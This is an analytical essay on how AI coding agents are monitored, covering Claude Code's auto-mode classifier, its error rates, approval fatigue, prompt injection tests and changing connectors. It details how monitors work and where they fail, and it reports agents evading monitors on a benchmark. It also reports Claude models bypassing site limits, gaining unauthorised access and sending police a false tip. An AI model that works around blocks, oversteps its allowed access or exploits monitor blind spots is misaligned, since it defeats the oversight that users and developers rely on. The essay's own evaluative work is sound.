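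Reads can gather secrets even without an attacker. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks that they could complete without collecting unnecessary personal data. In one example, the agent needs a single vital sign but also retrieves the patient's national ID and home address. The agents collected data they didn't need in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Those that completed more tasks tended to do so more often, though GPT-5.1 had a high completion rate (85.7%) and a fairly low rate of unnecessary collection (20.6%).

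Zhang and colleagues then asked each agent a question designed to draw out a private detail, and the agents revealed it in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases. The agents often failed to protect what was in their context, but these figures don't measure how often data would leak in practice, since users may rarely ask such questions. When a task requires a report, a monitor that exempts reads has to catch every unnecessary detail in it. MCPHunt showed that agents often copy access keys into reports that users requested.

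A monitor that checks reads would have to limit which fields the agent may request, not just which tools it may call, because in PrivacyPeek the same tool can return one field of a patient's record or all of them. Collecting some data is itself a violation, because European data protection law requires organisations to collect only what they need. A later check on writes cannot undo a read that broke this rule.

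Some attacks cause harm without any write calls. In one of the adaptive attacks on RATION, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The agent looked up the right customer and received the correct amount, $75.89, but an altered tool description led it to tell the user $80. Every tool call was legitimate, and only the answer was wrong, which RATION does not check.

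## Measurements from approval systems in use

Many of the benchmark results depend on a hypothetical reviewer, such as the perfect approver in Kim and colleagues' tests. Real reviewers get tired and click through prompts, and measuring how much this matters requires data from people using real products.

The best-documented product is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, most of those decisions are made by a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on paid individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

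### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In the August count, the figure was 97%. Anthropic believes that many people have stopped reading the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of this. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of it. Auto mode's classifier allowed 99.6% of harmless calls in one test. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve every request. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

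Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. So for a large share of users, the realistic alternative to an automated monitor is no review.

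### How auto mode divides up tool calls

Auto mode lets some tool calls run immediately and sends the rest to the classifier.

| Tool call | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, searching text | Runs immediately | Cannot change anything |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs immediately | The user can review and undo the edit |
| Calls covered by a narrow rule of the user's, such as running a code formatter | Runs immediately | The user has already approved them |
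| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files outside the project | Goes to the classifier | Could do real damage |

Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

Auto mode exempts reads for the same reason Shavit does, but it also exempts some writes. An agent that copies an access key from a configuration file into a report in the same project makes two exempt calls, so nothing checks this kind of copying, which Li and colleagues found to be common. The classifier can intervene only when the agent later tries to send the report somewhere. Anthropic has since narrowed the exemption for reads. A release on 1 September added a one-time prompt before the first read outside the working folders, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an article in a guide to Claude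 Code.

For each remaining call, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tools, which might contain planted text. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier can block the call without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the secrets to be sent.

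The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't distinguish a number found in a search from one the agent made up. Anthropic also tested a version that received the full transcript, which was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked some that users had clearly asked for.

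The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only on a minority.

More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security settings and skipping a required review. By default, only the code repository the user is working in counts as trusted, but a company can add its own servers and services. The classifier also interprets permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

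When the classifier blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is available. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

### Checking the destination

By August, Anthropic had added rules on where the agent may send secrets and other confidential material. Before the agent uploads code or opens a pull request, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same upload command may be routine when it goes to the team's private repository but a leak when it goes to a public one, so a label on the tool, like those in MCP's annotations, can't distinguish the two.

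The classifier has instructions never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

The rules are meant for cases like one inside Anthropic, where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then, with no attacker involved, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do.

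Auto mode's decision depends on who can read the data at its destination, which makes it closer to information-flow control than a simple list of risky tools is. But it does not attach labels that follow the data. The classifier has to recognise sensitive material from the tool calls and the user's messages, without seeing the file or email it came from. It would probably recognise an access key, but a customer's name or an unannounced product might look like ordinary text.

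### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The overeager actions in the second set were real cases in which Claude, while trying to help, attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
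| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would block 85 of every 1,000 harmless calls. The second stage clears 81 of those, so 4 remain blocked. In a session with 100 harmless calls, at least one wrongful block would be almost certain with the first stage alone, but with both stages the chance is about one in three, if the errors are independent. A wrongful block usually leads to one retry, because the agent can try something else.

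The second stage also clears some calls that the first was right to flag, including 39 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks and roughly a tenth of the overeager actions. Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rates by stopping after the first stage, but the frequent interruptions might well have led users to turn the checks off.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, since Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused a request or someone flagged a problem afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample of use by Anthropic's staff, who may use Claude Code differently from its customers.

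In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the PR's history on the server, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't prevent these misses, because the classifier already flags the commands as dangerous.

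### People and the classifier on the same commands

In the most direct comparison of human and automatic review, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but did not run it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

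The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the testers would have stopped only six that the classifier missed. Another 110 got past both. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, yet the classifier allowed about one in nine.

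People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because testers should have refused every one of these commands. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline.

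The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own projects were at risk. A developer who knows a codebase might notice that a command targets the wrong server, and would have more reason to care. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. I expect developers would do better on their own projects, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

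The study does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The 0.4% from March suggests the number was small, but Anthropic had changed the classifier by August.

### Records from ordinary use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each one separately for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

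Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The shares among all sessions could be far lower. The comparison between modes could also be misleading if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

A bigger problem is that users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better, because those are the sessions where a serious accident is possible.

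Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty, because the grader could share the classifier's typical mistake of inferring more permission than the user gave. It would then record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for, which would hide some of auto mode's failures. Anthropic does not report having people check the grades.

Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had seen made sense, which is encouraging but is only one person's experience.

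Among companies that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests. This may partly reflect who chose to turn it on, since keen users of coding agents probably produced more pull requests already. Claude also worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which follows fairly directly from removing prompts.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these comparisons while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It did publish the 17% miss rate in March, which counts in its favour. Independent researchers would still need access to the sessions to settle the questions about selection and grading.

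### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld attacks is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them.

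In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, making 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attack success without automatic review | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
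| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is very weak evidence about what auto mode adds. An average of 0.09% amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three Claude models, so the monitor had almost nothing left to stop. Shavit's live pilot had the same problem. The test was also smaller than the number of attempts suggests, because they were repeated runs of only 72 scenarios.

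The OpenAI figures are more informative about monitoring. Codex's Auto-review mode, which also uses automatic checks in place of the user's approval, cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. This is the closest published comparison between the two companies' approval systems, but the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model. The test also used its own browser tools, so it left out the protections that each company builds into its browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

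Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. It said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access.

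### Whether stopping most attacks is enough

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", because in web security 95% is a failing grade. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better-than-even chance that at least one gets through. Real attackers can improve these odds by studying what failed.

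Anthropic argues that the acceptable miss rate depends on how the user would otherwise check the agent's actions. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who runs an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The data on users' settings and the tester study suggest that few users review that carefully. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

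The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different kinds of harm. A monitor that catches 83% of an agent's honest mistakes should prevent a similar share of the damage, since the agent isn't trying to evade it. An attacker looks for gaps in the monitor, so an average over a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to what that attacker can achieve. Willison's standard is the right one for a company whose agent reads text from strangers and can also reach the company's secrets. Anthropic largely accepts this in its reply to Rehberger, where it tells users to rely on isolation against a determined attacker.

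An agent can also behave like an attacker when it keeps trying to finish a task after the monitor has refused. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. Given three attempts at each task, agents tried to get around the monitor up to 98% of the time without being told to, and succeeded up to 88% of the time. The tasks leave an agent no permitted way to succeed, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary work. These results show why auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks.

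### Connectors that change after approval

People also approve tools when they first connect them, and that approval can go out of date. A connector links an assistant to an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox, and the service's developer can change the connector at any time. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by the security company PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors for the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) changed. A Russian news article, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), covered the study on 21 July.

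The changes included:

- 1,686 new tools on existing connectors;
- 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, which affect when the model uses a tool;
- 283 connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context;
- 21 connectors that had been entirely read-only and gained tools that write.

Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. According to PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, users rarely receive a notice or a new request for consent. Its headline figure of one change every nine minutes adds up changes across the whole catalogue. At the average rate, a business with ten connectors could expect three or four of them to change over the six weeks of the study. The study counts changes in what connectors can do, and most of these may be useful features that never cause harm.

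The changes matter most for methods that assess tools in advance. A connector that was only a source when a company reviewed it may be a sink a month later, and a toxic flow analysis done at the time of the review would not include the new path. Auto mode is less exposed because it sends each call to an outside tool to the classifier. But if a user has told Claude Code to always allow a tool, that rule would presumably still apply after the developer changed what the tool does.

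Restoring the original text of rewritten tool descriptions stopped most of the adaptive attacks on RATION. But there were more than a thousand legitimate-looking rewrites in six weeks, so a company that restored the original each time would often bring back outdated text. Reviewing every change instead would create a new source of approval fatigue.

A connector may also pass data to companies other than the one it is named for. Antipov reports that PromptArmor examined 487 Claude connectors and found 189 that could send requests to other AI providers. For example, a search of the user's Zoom meetings might send the query to outside models that Zoom uses. A monitor that checks the call to Zoom would not record this second transfer.

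### Unintended actions on real systems

Companies that build agents also monitor them during tests and internal work, and their reports show how these monitors perform when something goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

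Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious one because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Three incidents are too few for a meaningful success rate, but the missed incident supports withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier, as auto mode does.

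OpenAI had a related problem that month with an agent that reached an outside chatbot. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the connection. A later review found other cases of outside access that the monitor had rated too low, sometimes because the agent got nothing useful and the monitor therefore classified the connection as failed. An alert after 12 minutes helps an investigation, but it can't retrieve data that has already left. OpenAI then added two controls that block such connections, either of which would have been enough.

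On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or access token, and bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact.

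The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips, and Claude submitted one saying that it might have information. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

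Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they did not rule out submitting forms. A rule about the effect of an action would have covered this case better than a list of forbidden actions. An engineering manager at Garner Health, one of the companies Vorwerck interviewed, has set auto mode not to approve anything that communicates with another person. That rule would have blocked the form if the classifier had recognised it as a message to the police.

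Most of the behaviour in the October report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude can still do this when it has permission to read a website, because the same browser or web tool can also submit forms and run searches that the site's owner has restricted. A monitor that treats all web browsing as reading would therefore miss this behaviour.

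By the end of August, Anthropic had put a live classifier on its internal tests. It blocks a call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But it targeted attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, and the agent that wrote to the police was meant to have web access. After the October findings, the company cut off live web access for all internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
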